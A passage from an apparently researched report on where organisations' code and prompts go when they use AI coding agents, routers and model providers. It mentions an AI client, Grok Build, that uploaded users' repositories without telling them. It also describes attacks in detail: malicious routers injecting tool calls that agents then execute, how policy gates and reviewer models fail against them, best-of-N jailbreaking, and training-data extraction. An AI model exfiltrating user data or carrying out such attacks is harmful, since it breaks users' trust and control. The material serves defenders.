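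The client's own logs are a weaker check. Codex can export records of its activity to a server the organisation chooses, but OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says this export is off by default and omits prompts unless the user chooses to include them. A client that uploads files without telling the user may also not log the upload.

A clean result applies only to the version, account and settings tested. The organisation should repeat the test after each update and occasionally between updates, because a company can use its server to change what the client sends, as xAI did. The proxy records only what leaves the machine, so it cannot show what Cursor's servers keep or pass on.

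### Why a new model may change nothing here

The client software sends these uploads, so they can continue whichever model the organisation chooses. Cursor's page warns that even with a customer's own key, requests go through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt. A company that connects its own provider to Cursor therefore sends data to that provider as well as to Cursor. By contrast, *Privacy and security*, from Zed, another code editor, states that the configured provider handles such requests under its own terms.

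When Claude Code uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, it normally turns off metrics, error reports and feedback uploads. Satisfaction surveys stay on, and the client still sends a site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist before opening a web page. An internal hostname could reveal the name of a confidential project. Anthropic's table of defaults has no entry for a custom address like the one in DeepSeek's instructions, so an organisation that uses one should switch off the extra traffic itself.

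Grok Build's terminal program now supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight ones, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). cereblab tested version 0.2.93 only with xAI's own model, but that version uploaded the user's repository whether or not the model answered, so it would probably have done the same with any other model. If so, a company could have sent its code to xAI even while running an open-weight model in its own building and keeping every prompt there.

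The organisation can prevent this by letting the client connect only to the chosen model's address, but some features may then stop working. For example, Claude Code can't open web pages if the network blocks Anthropic's server, unless the user turns off the hostname check.

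## Routers between the organisation and the model

An organisation that lets its client software connect to only one address often chooses the address of a router. Routers include commercial services such as OpenRouter, programs that organisations run themselves, and small resellers of access to well-known models.

### Why a router can read and change everything

Client software encrypts its requests with TLS, the method that also protects web pages. TLS protects data between the two ends of a connection, and a router splits the path into two connections. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router ends the client's connection and opens a separate one to the provider. In between, the prompt, the answer and everything the tools receive and return exist on the router in readable form. Nobody has to break the encryption, because the customer gave the client the router's address.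 (The paper also proposes AEGIS, a router that runs in a protected part of the processor so that its own operator cannot read the traffic.)

The data a router can read includes any password in a file the model has opened. Copying the password does not change the traffic, so the client cannot detect it.

A router can change an answer just as easily. If it swaps the test command in the earlier Mistral example for a harmful one, VS Code still receives a correctly formatted tool call over an encrypted connection. TLS proves that the answer came from the router, but not that it matches what the model wrote. Providers could prove that it matches by signing their answers, but Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found no major provider that signs tool calls. They also built a tampering router and connected four agent clients to it, including Claude Code and Codex, and none checked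 whether the answers were genuine.

An altered answer does the most harm when software acts on it. A person who gets a strange reply from a chatbot can ignore it, but a coding agent runs commands with the programmer's access rights, often without asking first. Choosing a more careful model doesn't help. A model may refuse to follow instructions that an attacker hides in material it reads (*prompt injection*), but a router can change the answer after the model has finished.

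### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. They opened an account on each router and ran a coding agent through it on practice tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from harmful commands. The agent carried out every tool call it received, while the sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A separate agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

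As bait, the researchers also let the routers see monitored credentials for Amazon's cloud and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

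This breakdown comes from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), which took it from the full paper. The paper's abstract does not identify which routers used the credentials, and Crosley wrongly blamed 17 of the paid routers in an earlier version of the post.

The counts are minimums. One router behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and another altered commands only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. Other routers may misbehave only under conditions that the tests never met. A router also counted as misusing a credential only if someone later used it, so the table omits any operator who copied a credential but had not yet used it.

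The sample of paid routers is too small to show whether they are safer than free ones. The rate was 3.6% for paid routers (1 in 28) and 2% for free routers, but the 95% confidence interval for the paid rate runs from about 0.1% to 18%.

Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues did not test OpenRouter, LiteLLM (a popular program for running your own router) or private company gateways, so the percentages don't apply to those.

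### Chains of routers

A reseller may buy access from another router. Liu and colleagues describe a developer who buys from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller gets access from a larger aggregator, which goes through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. The developer configures only the first address and cannot see the others, yet every company on the path can read and change the traffic.

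Suppose a request passes through four routers, and each has a probability of *p* = 9/428, or about 2.1%, of being one that injects code. If the four are independent, the probability that at least one of them injects code is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

Real routers are probably not independent, since resellers share software and suppliers. With this value of *p*, dependence could lower the result a lot but hardly raise it. The chance would be 2.1% if one operator ran all four routers, and 4*p*, or 8.4%, if bad routers never appeared together in the same chain.

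*p* is much less certain. It comes from resellers and free community services, so it is weak evidence about a chain of established companies. For a chain of cheap resellers it could be too low, because the tests may have missed some attacks. It is also a share of routers, not requests, and a router that injects code may leave most requests alone.

Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues showed how easily strangers' traffic can end up on an unknown machine. In one, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups where router operators trade access. Others used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or someone else had reused the key.

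They also set up badly secured routers at 20 domain names and 20 internet addresses. These received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other operators eventually routed traffic through them. About 2 billion tokens passed through, exposing 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), Codex ran commands without asking the user, so an attacker could have run a command simply by changing an answer. That share may be lower among company programmers who use official services.

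### What the client can check

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can set up without the provider's help. They used synthetic attacks, so the results may not carry over to real ones.

A *policy gate* blocks commands that download from a domain, or install a package, that is not on an approved list. In the main test, it blocked all 1,000 malicious commands and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. When the attacker knew about the gate and planned around it, the gate blocked nothing.

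*Anomaly screening* scores each tool call by how suspicious it looks. It flagged 89% of simple command replacements, but only about half of the attacks that substituted a malicious package or waited for a condition. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which would mean about 20 false alarms in a session with 300 harmless calls, compared with three for the gate. When its false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of simple replacements and almost none of the package substitutions.

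The third defence is a log of every request and answer, which takes up about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. After an attack, the organisation can use the log to find out which sessions went through the bad router and which passwords it has to change, but the log does not prevent attacks.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues studied what agents do after receiving an altered answer. They ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode behind a tampering router on three real programming problems. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand and inserted one into each run, for 1,200 runs per setup. In the crudest version, the router replaced the model's answer with the malicious call. In subtler versions, it added the call to the genuine answer, rewrote the explanation to match, or used a model to generate a new answer with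 the call blended in.

None of the agents blocked any of the malicious calls, and several more restrictive modes also failed. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to only read files, but it relies on instructions to the model for this, so it did not stop a call that the model never wrote. Some clients have a built-in reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, but its requests went through the same router and could also be tampered with.

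Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which the user approves actions one by one, so their 0% does not show that human approval is useless. A user who looked only at the finished work might still have missed the attack. In a test of the crudest version of the attack with four models, the share of tasks solved fell by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models and by about seven with Kimi and Qwen.

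Results improved when the reviewer connected directly to its provider instead of through the router. The best of four reviewing models then blocked 64.4% of the crudest attacks, but none blocked more than 51.8% of the subtler ones. Some reviewers also blocked harmless calls, which made up as much as 53% of the calls Kimi blocked.

A list of approved domains and packages blocked only 31% to 44% of the attacks that Fu and colleagues tested, but 100% of those that Liu and colleagues tested. The results differ because the attacks were different. Those in Liu and colleagues' test all downloaded from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package, which the list is designed to block. A quarter of the calls that Fu and colleagues wrote were meant to put bugs into the code, which the list can't detect. Fu and colleagues' percentages depend on this mix of attacks, and they ran each combination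 only once.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no client-side check can currently prove that a router passed on the provider's answer unchanged. They propose that providers sign each tool call together with the model's name and a random number chosen by the client, so the client can verify the call before acting on it. Signatures would expose tampering, but a router could still copy every password it saw. For now, the only sure way to rule out tampering by a router is to connect directly to the provider.

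### The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026

An organisation that runs its own router does not have to trust a reseller, but it still has to trust the software's supplier. LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, is the most popular open-source router. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that the security firm Wiz finds it in about a third of cloud environments.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. They probably got the publishing credential through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, someone stole an access token from Trivy's project in late February. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its credentials but did not lock the intruders out completely. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used a credential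 that still worked to add malware to the version of Trivy that runs in build systems. The malware collected secrets from any build system that ran the scanner.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a credential exposed through Trivy, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives this as the likely origin. Liu and colleagues instead describe the attack as dependency confusion, in which a build system installs an attacker's package in place of the intended one. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* repeats their description. PyPI and LiteLLM were closer to the events, so their explanation is more credible.

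Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and its malware ran when someone started the router. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, and its malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. Installing the package was therefore enough to expose the machine, as *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explained the same day. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other computers, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI providers. It sent them to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own and installed a program that let the attackers run more software later.

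The published analyses describe theft of credentials, not changes to models' answers, but malicious code inside a router could have made such changes too.

A bug in the malware exposed the attack by starting so many processes that machines ran out of memory. A researcher at the company FutureSearch noticed this while testing a Cursor plugin that had installed LiteLLM automatically. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the company was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

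Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes and Trend Micro about three hours. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI data, which found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes. This is compatible with Trend Micro's figure of 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads on a normal day, or about 109,000 in 46 minutes. The bad versions would then account for 43% of the usual traffic, and many of the other installations would have been set to use a specific older version. At the same rate, three hours would give about 184,000 downloads of the bad versions. The shorter period seems more likely because LiteLLM and Hnyk nearly agree.

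The number of victims could be lower or higher than the number of downloads, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day, and one download can end up on many machines. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, but installed another package that depends on it. Hnyk's analysis also found 2,337 such packages, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed. LiteLLM states that customers who used its official Docker image, a ready-made installation with fixed package versions, were safe.

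These accounts name one victim, Mercor, a recruiting start-up valued at $10 billion that hires experts to help train AI models. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, called Mercor the first victim to admit publicly that the campaign had harmed it. The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, but this has not been confirmed. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

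### A second attack, and flaws in the router itself

LiteLLM distributed malware again on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that in May the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but forgot to revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to gain full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub, then released a malicious version 1.107.0.

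This time the official Docker images contained the malware too. LiteLLM had started signing its images after the March attack, but the company's own release system built and signed the malicious version (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*), so a customer who checked the signature would probably have accepted the image. Among other things, the malware stole the provider keys stored in the router's database.

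The package was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the Docker images stayed up for almost another hour. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). This figure is easy to confuse with the one from March. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

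PyPI or LiteLLM removed all of these versions within about three hours, even by the longest estimate. An organisation that waits a day before installing any new release would have avoided both attacks. But waiting also delays security fixes, and in 2026 LiteLLM needed many of them:

- Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* showed how an ordinary user could become an administrator and run code on the server. AI Beat (2026) notes that such an intruder could read every key and prompt and also insert tool calls into the answers that agents receive.
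- An August advisory that Crosley describes concerned a flaw through which any logged-in user could make the router send its provider keys to an outside address.
- Shriki's team at Wiz found that 9.6% of 3,074 LiteLLM routers reachable from the internet, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no login at all. Attackers were already exploiting another flaw the team found, which gave access to tools connected to the router.
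- A critical flaw published on 6 December lets people read files without logging in, according to OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026).

The 9.6% applies only to routers that anyone on the internet can reach. A router inside a company network is harder to attack, but an employee or an intruder on the network could still exploit some of these flaws.

### When the router delivers a different model

A router can also send requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. DeepSeek's servers similarly answer requests for a Claude model with one of DeepSeek's own, but DeepSeek discloses this in its instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It found some that swapped models without telling customers, as well as weaker performance and differences in safety behaviour.

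A swap can also change who receives the data. A company may have picked a provider because its contract forbids training on customers' documents, but the reseller may send those documents to a different provider with different terms. The company's own security tests also lose their value, because they covered a different model.

Asking the model for its name proves little, since the router can change the reply. The audit used two better methods. *Fingerprinting* compares the answers to selected questions with those that known models typically give. An *equality test* checks statistically whether answers from the reseller and from the official service could have come from the same model. This test needs many answers from each because a model's wording is partly random, so the same model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

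Neither method can prove that a model is genuine. According to the audit, a close enough imitation could pass both. A failed test doesn't prove fraud either, because a developer may have changed the official model without announcing it. Resellers also switch suppliers often, so a result can quickly go out of date.

Occasional swaps are harder to catch. Suppose a router swaps the model in 10% of requests, and a customer could recognise the wrong model from a single answer. With 20 test requests, the chance of seeing no swaps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 requests it falls to about 0.5%. These figures are optimistic, because one answer is rarely enough to identify a model. A router could also behave correctly at first, like the one in the study by Liu and colleagues that waited for 50 requests before misbehaving.

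The audit covered three model families and a limited set of resellers at one point in time. It did not estimate how often established routers swap models.

### What a router is good for

Organisations have sensible reasons to use a router. Shriki lists central management of keys, budgets, filters and monitoring. Employees get a key to the router and never see the provider's key, so an administrator can cancel one person's access without affecting anyone else's. A spending limit caps the bill if someone steals a key or an agent gets stuck in a loop, like the agent mentioned earlier that took 786 turns on a single task. A router can also switch to another provider during an outage.

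If every client goes through the same router, one log can show which documents the organisation sent to which provider. That log can include requests from delegated assistants, which Claude Code's main session log mostly left out. The router can also remove passwords and customers' names before forwarding a request, and the organisation has to set up this filter only once. The filter would not have caught Grok Build's uploads, which went to an address other than the model's.

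A router can log and filter traffic only because it can read everything that passes through it, which also makes it a valuable target. A full log contains a copy of every prompt, including any passwords the filter missed. The organisation should therefore keep its router off the public internet, replace the router's default key, set low spending limits on the provider keys it uses, and delete old logs.

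An organisation that uses only one provider may be able to get usage reports and spending limits from that provider. It can then connect directly, without a router, unless it needs the router's filter.

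## What the provider keeps and who else can obtain it

An organisation that connects directly to its provider does not send requests through a router, but the provider still receives every request in readable form. How long the provider keeps a copy depends on the contract, the features the client uses and, increasingly, the model the organisation chooses.

### From arrival to deletion

Suppose a request from VS Code reaches OpenAI with a database password in it, because the model opened a configuration file earlier in the session. OpenAI's servers decrypt the request, run the model, and may cache the model's intermediate numbers for reuse. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, these numbers can stay encrypted on the machine that computed them for up to 24 hours. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps its cache only in memory and deletes entries promptly after they expire.

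By default, OpenAI also keeps a log for detecting abuse, which can contain the prompt and the answer. It keeps this log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the log to protect its services or other people.

Some features require the provider to keep a further copy of the data, so two companies using the same model from the same provider can leave quite different amounts behind. VS Code can send requests in either of OpenAI's two formats. With the older one, Chat Completions, OpenAI normally stores nothing beyond the log. With the newer one, Responses, it stores the response for at least 30 days by default, though a client can switch this off. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.

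Deleting the configuration file from the programmer's machine does not delete these copies. A company that finds a password in a request should change the password at once rather than wait for the logs to expire.

The provider's employees may also read some of the stored data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, states that no employee can read retained conversations by default. If an automated filter flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

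### The ordinary terms of four services

The table compares what four companies promise business customers who have no special agreement. Its sources are the two pages on OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the data-handling page of Qwen Cloud (a service of the Chinese company Alibaba), and DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026).

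| Service | How long it keeps prompts and answers | Whether it trains on them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in the abuse log, and at least 30 days for stored responses | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days, or up to 2 years if a filter flags them | Only with the customer's permission |
| Qwen Cloud | Not after the answer, or 7 days if the client links the turns of a conversation | Never |
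| DeepSeek | No period given | No promise either way |

According to one of its pages, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, but according to another, it keeps no conversation content by default except with its most capable models. It is safer for a customer to plan for 30 days. Anthropic also keeps the scores its filters give to flagged chats for up to seven years, and anything a user submits as feedback for five years.

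On paper, Alibaba's default is stricter than either American company's, so a provider's nationality is a poor guide to its terms. However, customers cannot check whether any of the four companies deletes what it promises to delete.

Under DeepSeek's terms, its privacy policy does not cover the data of people who use a customer's product. The terms also do not set a retention period or rule out training. In the privacy policy, which covers its own apps and websites, DeepSeek (2026) states that it keeps users' input for as long as they have an account, stores it in China and uses it to improve its models. A company that connects DeepSeek's service to an internal system should probably assume that DeepSeek treats its prompts similarly unless they have a separate written agreement.

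A DeepSeek customer would have little recourse after a leak. DeepSeek limits its total liability to the fees the customer has used in the past twelve months, so a company that spent $500 in that period could recover at most $500. Chinese law governs the contract, and disputes go to a court in the place where DeepSeek has its registered office.

### Exceptions to zero data retention

Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention agreements, but customers have to request them, and both companies make exceptions.

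Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days and data from its code-execution tool for up to 30, regardless of any agreement. It warns customers not to rely on its servers to block such features, so a programmer can use one without realising that the agreement doesn't cover it. Each agreement applies to only one organisation, even if others share its account. If a filter flags a session, Anthropic may still keep it for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

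Since June 2026, retention has also depended on the model. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for what it calls *Covered Models*, which include Claude Fable 5 and its successors. A company with a zero-retention agreement that switches from an older Claude model to Fable 5.2 may therefore have to accept having its data stored. This should not happen by accident, because Anthropic's servers reject requests to Claude Fable 5 until the customer has enabled retention. The customer can do this for one workspace without changing the others.

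Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A filter that examines each request separately and then discards it may miss the pattern.

Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. In September, Anthropic offered a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse it, and their staff review anything suspicious that the systems find. Anthropic began rolling this out in the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

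OpenAI announced a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and presented it as a way to keep offering zero retention. But OpenAI's documentation allows it to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. In one version of this, OpenAI's employees may read requests that a filter has flagged. A purchasing department that approves "OpenAI with zero retention" should therefore ask which models and features the approval covers, and check again when either changes.

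### A court order in 2025

A court order overrides a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted its users' conversations as possible evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reported that it also covered businesses using OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. A company that had connected an OpenAI model with its own key on standard terms therefore lost the 30-day limit because of a lawsuit that didn't involve it.

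Willison (2025) thought API customers might move to providers whose retention policies were not subject to the order. Moving would have avoided this order, but the new provider could receive a similar one. A zero-retention agreement is better protection, because a provider cannot preserve or hand over data it never stored.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, as the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) confirmed two weeks later. But OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to continue preserving the output of certain accounts that the two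 sides had agreed on. OpenAI might therefore have kept an American business customer's request from June 2025 well past its normal deletion date.

The publishers also asked OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample excluded API customers and the business versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those. Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026.

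According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang considered three safeguards sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the data. Removing names would protect a company less than a private person, because source code or a description of an unreleased product can identify its owner. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

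### An open database and a breached supplier

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz looked for DeepSeek systems exposed to the internet. Wiz reports that within minutes they found a database that let anyone run any query without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats and secret keys in plain text. The oldest entry dated from 6 January. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

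One chat can produce many log entries, so a million entries could come from far fewer conversations. Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had found the database first. The incident also shows a weakness of retention terms. Engineers often copy requests into operational logs to investigate faults, so a provider can delete conversations from its main storage on schedule and still have the same text in a forgotten log.

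A breach at one of the provider's suppliers can expose data as well. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure how API customers used its account website, but stopped after a breach at Mixpanel in November 2025. According to OpenAI's notice, Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported customer data. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, answers, passwords or API keys, because OpenAI had never sent those to Mixpanel.

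A zero-retention agreement would not have helped here, since it covers prompts and answers but not account details. Criminals could use the stolen list to find out which employee manages a company's OpenAI account and send that person a convincing message asking for the key.

### Prompts sent on to other companies

A provider may deliberately send prompts to another company. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. DeepSeek had sent the full text of prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

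DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that it needed the transfers to improve security and the app's interface. The regulator said neither purpose required whole prompts. DeepSeek had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, and the regulator told it to delete those already transferred. The case shows that the recipients can include companies a customer has never heard of, but it concerned the consumer app and does not prove that DeepSeek passed on requests from business customers.

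Berlin's data protection commissioner called DeepSeek's transfers to China unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). Neither company removed it. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, argues that the commissioner applied the wrong part of the law. Users' input goes directly to a Chinese company, and the European regulators' own guidelines do not count direct collection as a transfer. DeepSeek must still follow the EU's other data protection rules.

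A European company that connects DeepSeek to its own systems cannot rely on this argument, because it already holds its customers' data and sends them to China itself. EU law treats this as an ordinary transfer, so the company would have to justify it and put safeguards in place.

### When prompts become training data

A model can *memorise* parts of its training data, meaning it can reproduce them word for word. Researchers usually test this by giving the model the beginning of a passage from that data and checking whether it continues with the original text. A model's answers are partly random, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again. If the model produces a secret in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

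Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data instead. The researchers spent about $200 and recovered more than 10,000 of these passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

Later models still memorise training text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue it. The researchers recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. With best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many variations of a prompt until one works, they recovered about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which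 eventually refused to continue.

These percentages overstate the risk to a typical company document. A famous novel appears in training data many times, in full and in quotations, and models memorise repeated text much more readily. An attacker would also need to know how the document begins. But agents repeat text too, so a provider that trained on the requests from the earlier fifty-turn example without removing duplicates would expose the model to the same password 41 times.

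None of this can happen to data that the provider does not train on. Running a model does not change its parameters, so a prompt leaves no trace in the model once the computation is over. The risk therefore exists only if the contract permits training. If it does, deleting a stored prompt later is of limited use, because this does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### What outsiders can infer without a copy

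Even if the provider stores nothing, someone watching the network can learn something from encrypted traffic. Most services *stream* their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model has written it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces, and these patterns tend to vary with the topic.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could use these patterns to pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each to 28 models many times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. Then they trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces.

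For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of target conversations found. McDonald and Bar Or also calculated that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, the classifiers for many models could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms.

That last result is less certain than it looks. If a classifier raises no false alarms on *N* unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. Even if all 11,716 questions had been used for testing, there could be as many as 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with at most 0.2 correct ones. More than nine in ten alarms could then be wrong. The classifiers clearly detect a signal, but the experiment was too small to show that an observer could reliably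 pick out rare conversations from a large population. It also tested only single questions, not long sessions with a coding agent, so it does not show how well the method works on those.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures after the researchers contacted them. OpenAI, for example, adds random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer so that the piece's size reveals less. In the tests, random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. An organisation that switches providers should ask whether the new one has such protection. The organisation can also turn off streaming where users don't need to watch the answer appear, which hides the sizes of the pieces but not the total length.

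A cache shared by all of a provider's customers can also leak what they send. The provider answers faster if it has already processed the beginning of a request, so an attacker can send a guessed text and measure the delay. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared response times for requests that should and should not have been in the cache. It detected sharing between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI, and several changed their systems or documentation after the researchers notified them.

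This attack is mainly useful for confirming a guess. An attacker with a copy of a leaked contract might learn that someone else is working with it, but discovering a contract they had not seen would be slow. Providers can prevent the attack by giving each customer a separate cache. OpenAI and Anthropic now state that organisations do not share caches, so the leak is mostly a concern with smaller providers and with servers that an organisation shares among its own departments.

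### What a new provider changes in law

EU law calls a company that handles personal data on another's behalf a *data processor*, and it requires a contract between the two. Connecting a new provider therefore usually means signing a new contract and checking a new list of subcontractors. The terms GitHub negotiated for its built-in models may not apply when a customer uses their own key.

When a company uses a model through a cloud service, the data processor may be the model's developer rather than the cloud provider. Anthropic states that Amazon is the processor when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. With Claude in Microsoft Foundry, the processor is Anthropic. Google's cloud offers both arrangements. A company that uses its existing cloud account to avoid sending data to a new recipient may therefore still be sending it to one.

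OpenAI lets eligible customers choose where it stores their data, but in most regions this does not determine where the model runs. Of the ten regions OpenAI lists, only the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates offer both local storage and local processing. If a British company chooses the UK, OpenAI stores its content there but may process it elsewhere. Account details and usage statistics can leave the chosen region even where local processing is available.

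An organisation using an open-weight model can choose which country the model runs in, regardless of who developed it. GitHub and Microsoft, for example, run the Kimi model in the United States. The American hosting company DigitalOcean (2026) runs DeepSeek's models on its own infrastructure and states that it stores neither inputs nor outputs. The January 2025 database and the transfers to Volcano Engine would not have affected prompts sent to DigitalOcean.

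When a customer moves from DeepSeek's own service to DigitalOcean, its data falls under American law instead of Chinese law, and an American court could order DigitalOcean to preserve logs, as one ordered OpenAI to do. Storing the data in Europe does not fully prevent this, because US authorities can legally demand data that an American company controls abroad. Alibaba Cloud offers its models from Frankfurt, but a Chinese company still runs the service. An organisation worried about foreign governments has to consider where the servers are and which country's courts and agencies can give orders to the company that operates them.

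## Models that arrive tampered with

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines no longer sends prompts to a provider, but it has to trust the download. The file may run malicious code when someone loads it. Even if it contains no malicious code, the model may have learned unwanted behaviour that appears only in use. A check for malicious code will not find this behaviour, because it is stored in the model's parameters, which are numbers and not code.

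### Why loading a model can run code

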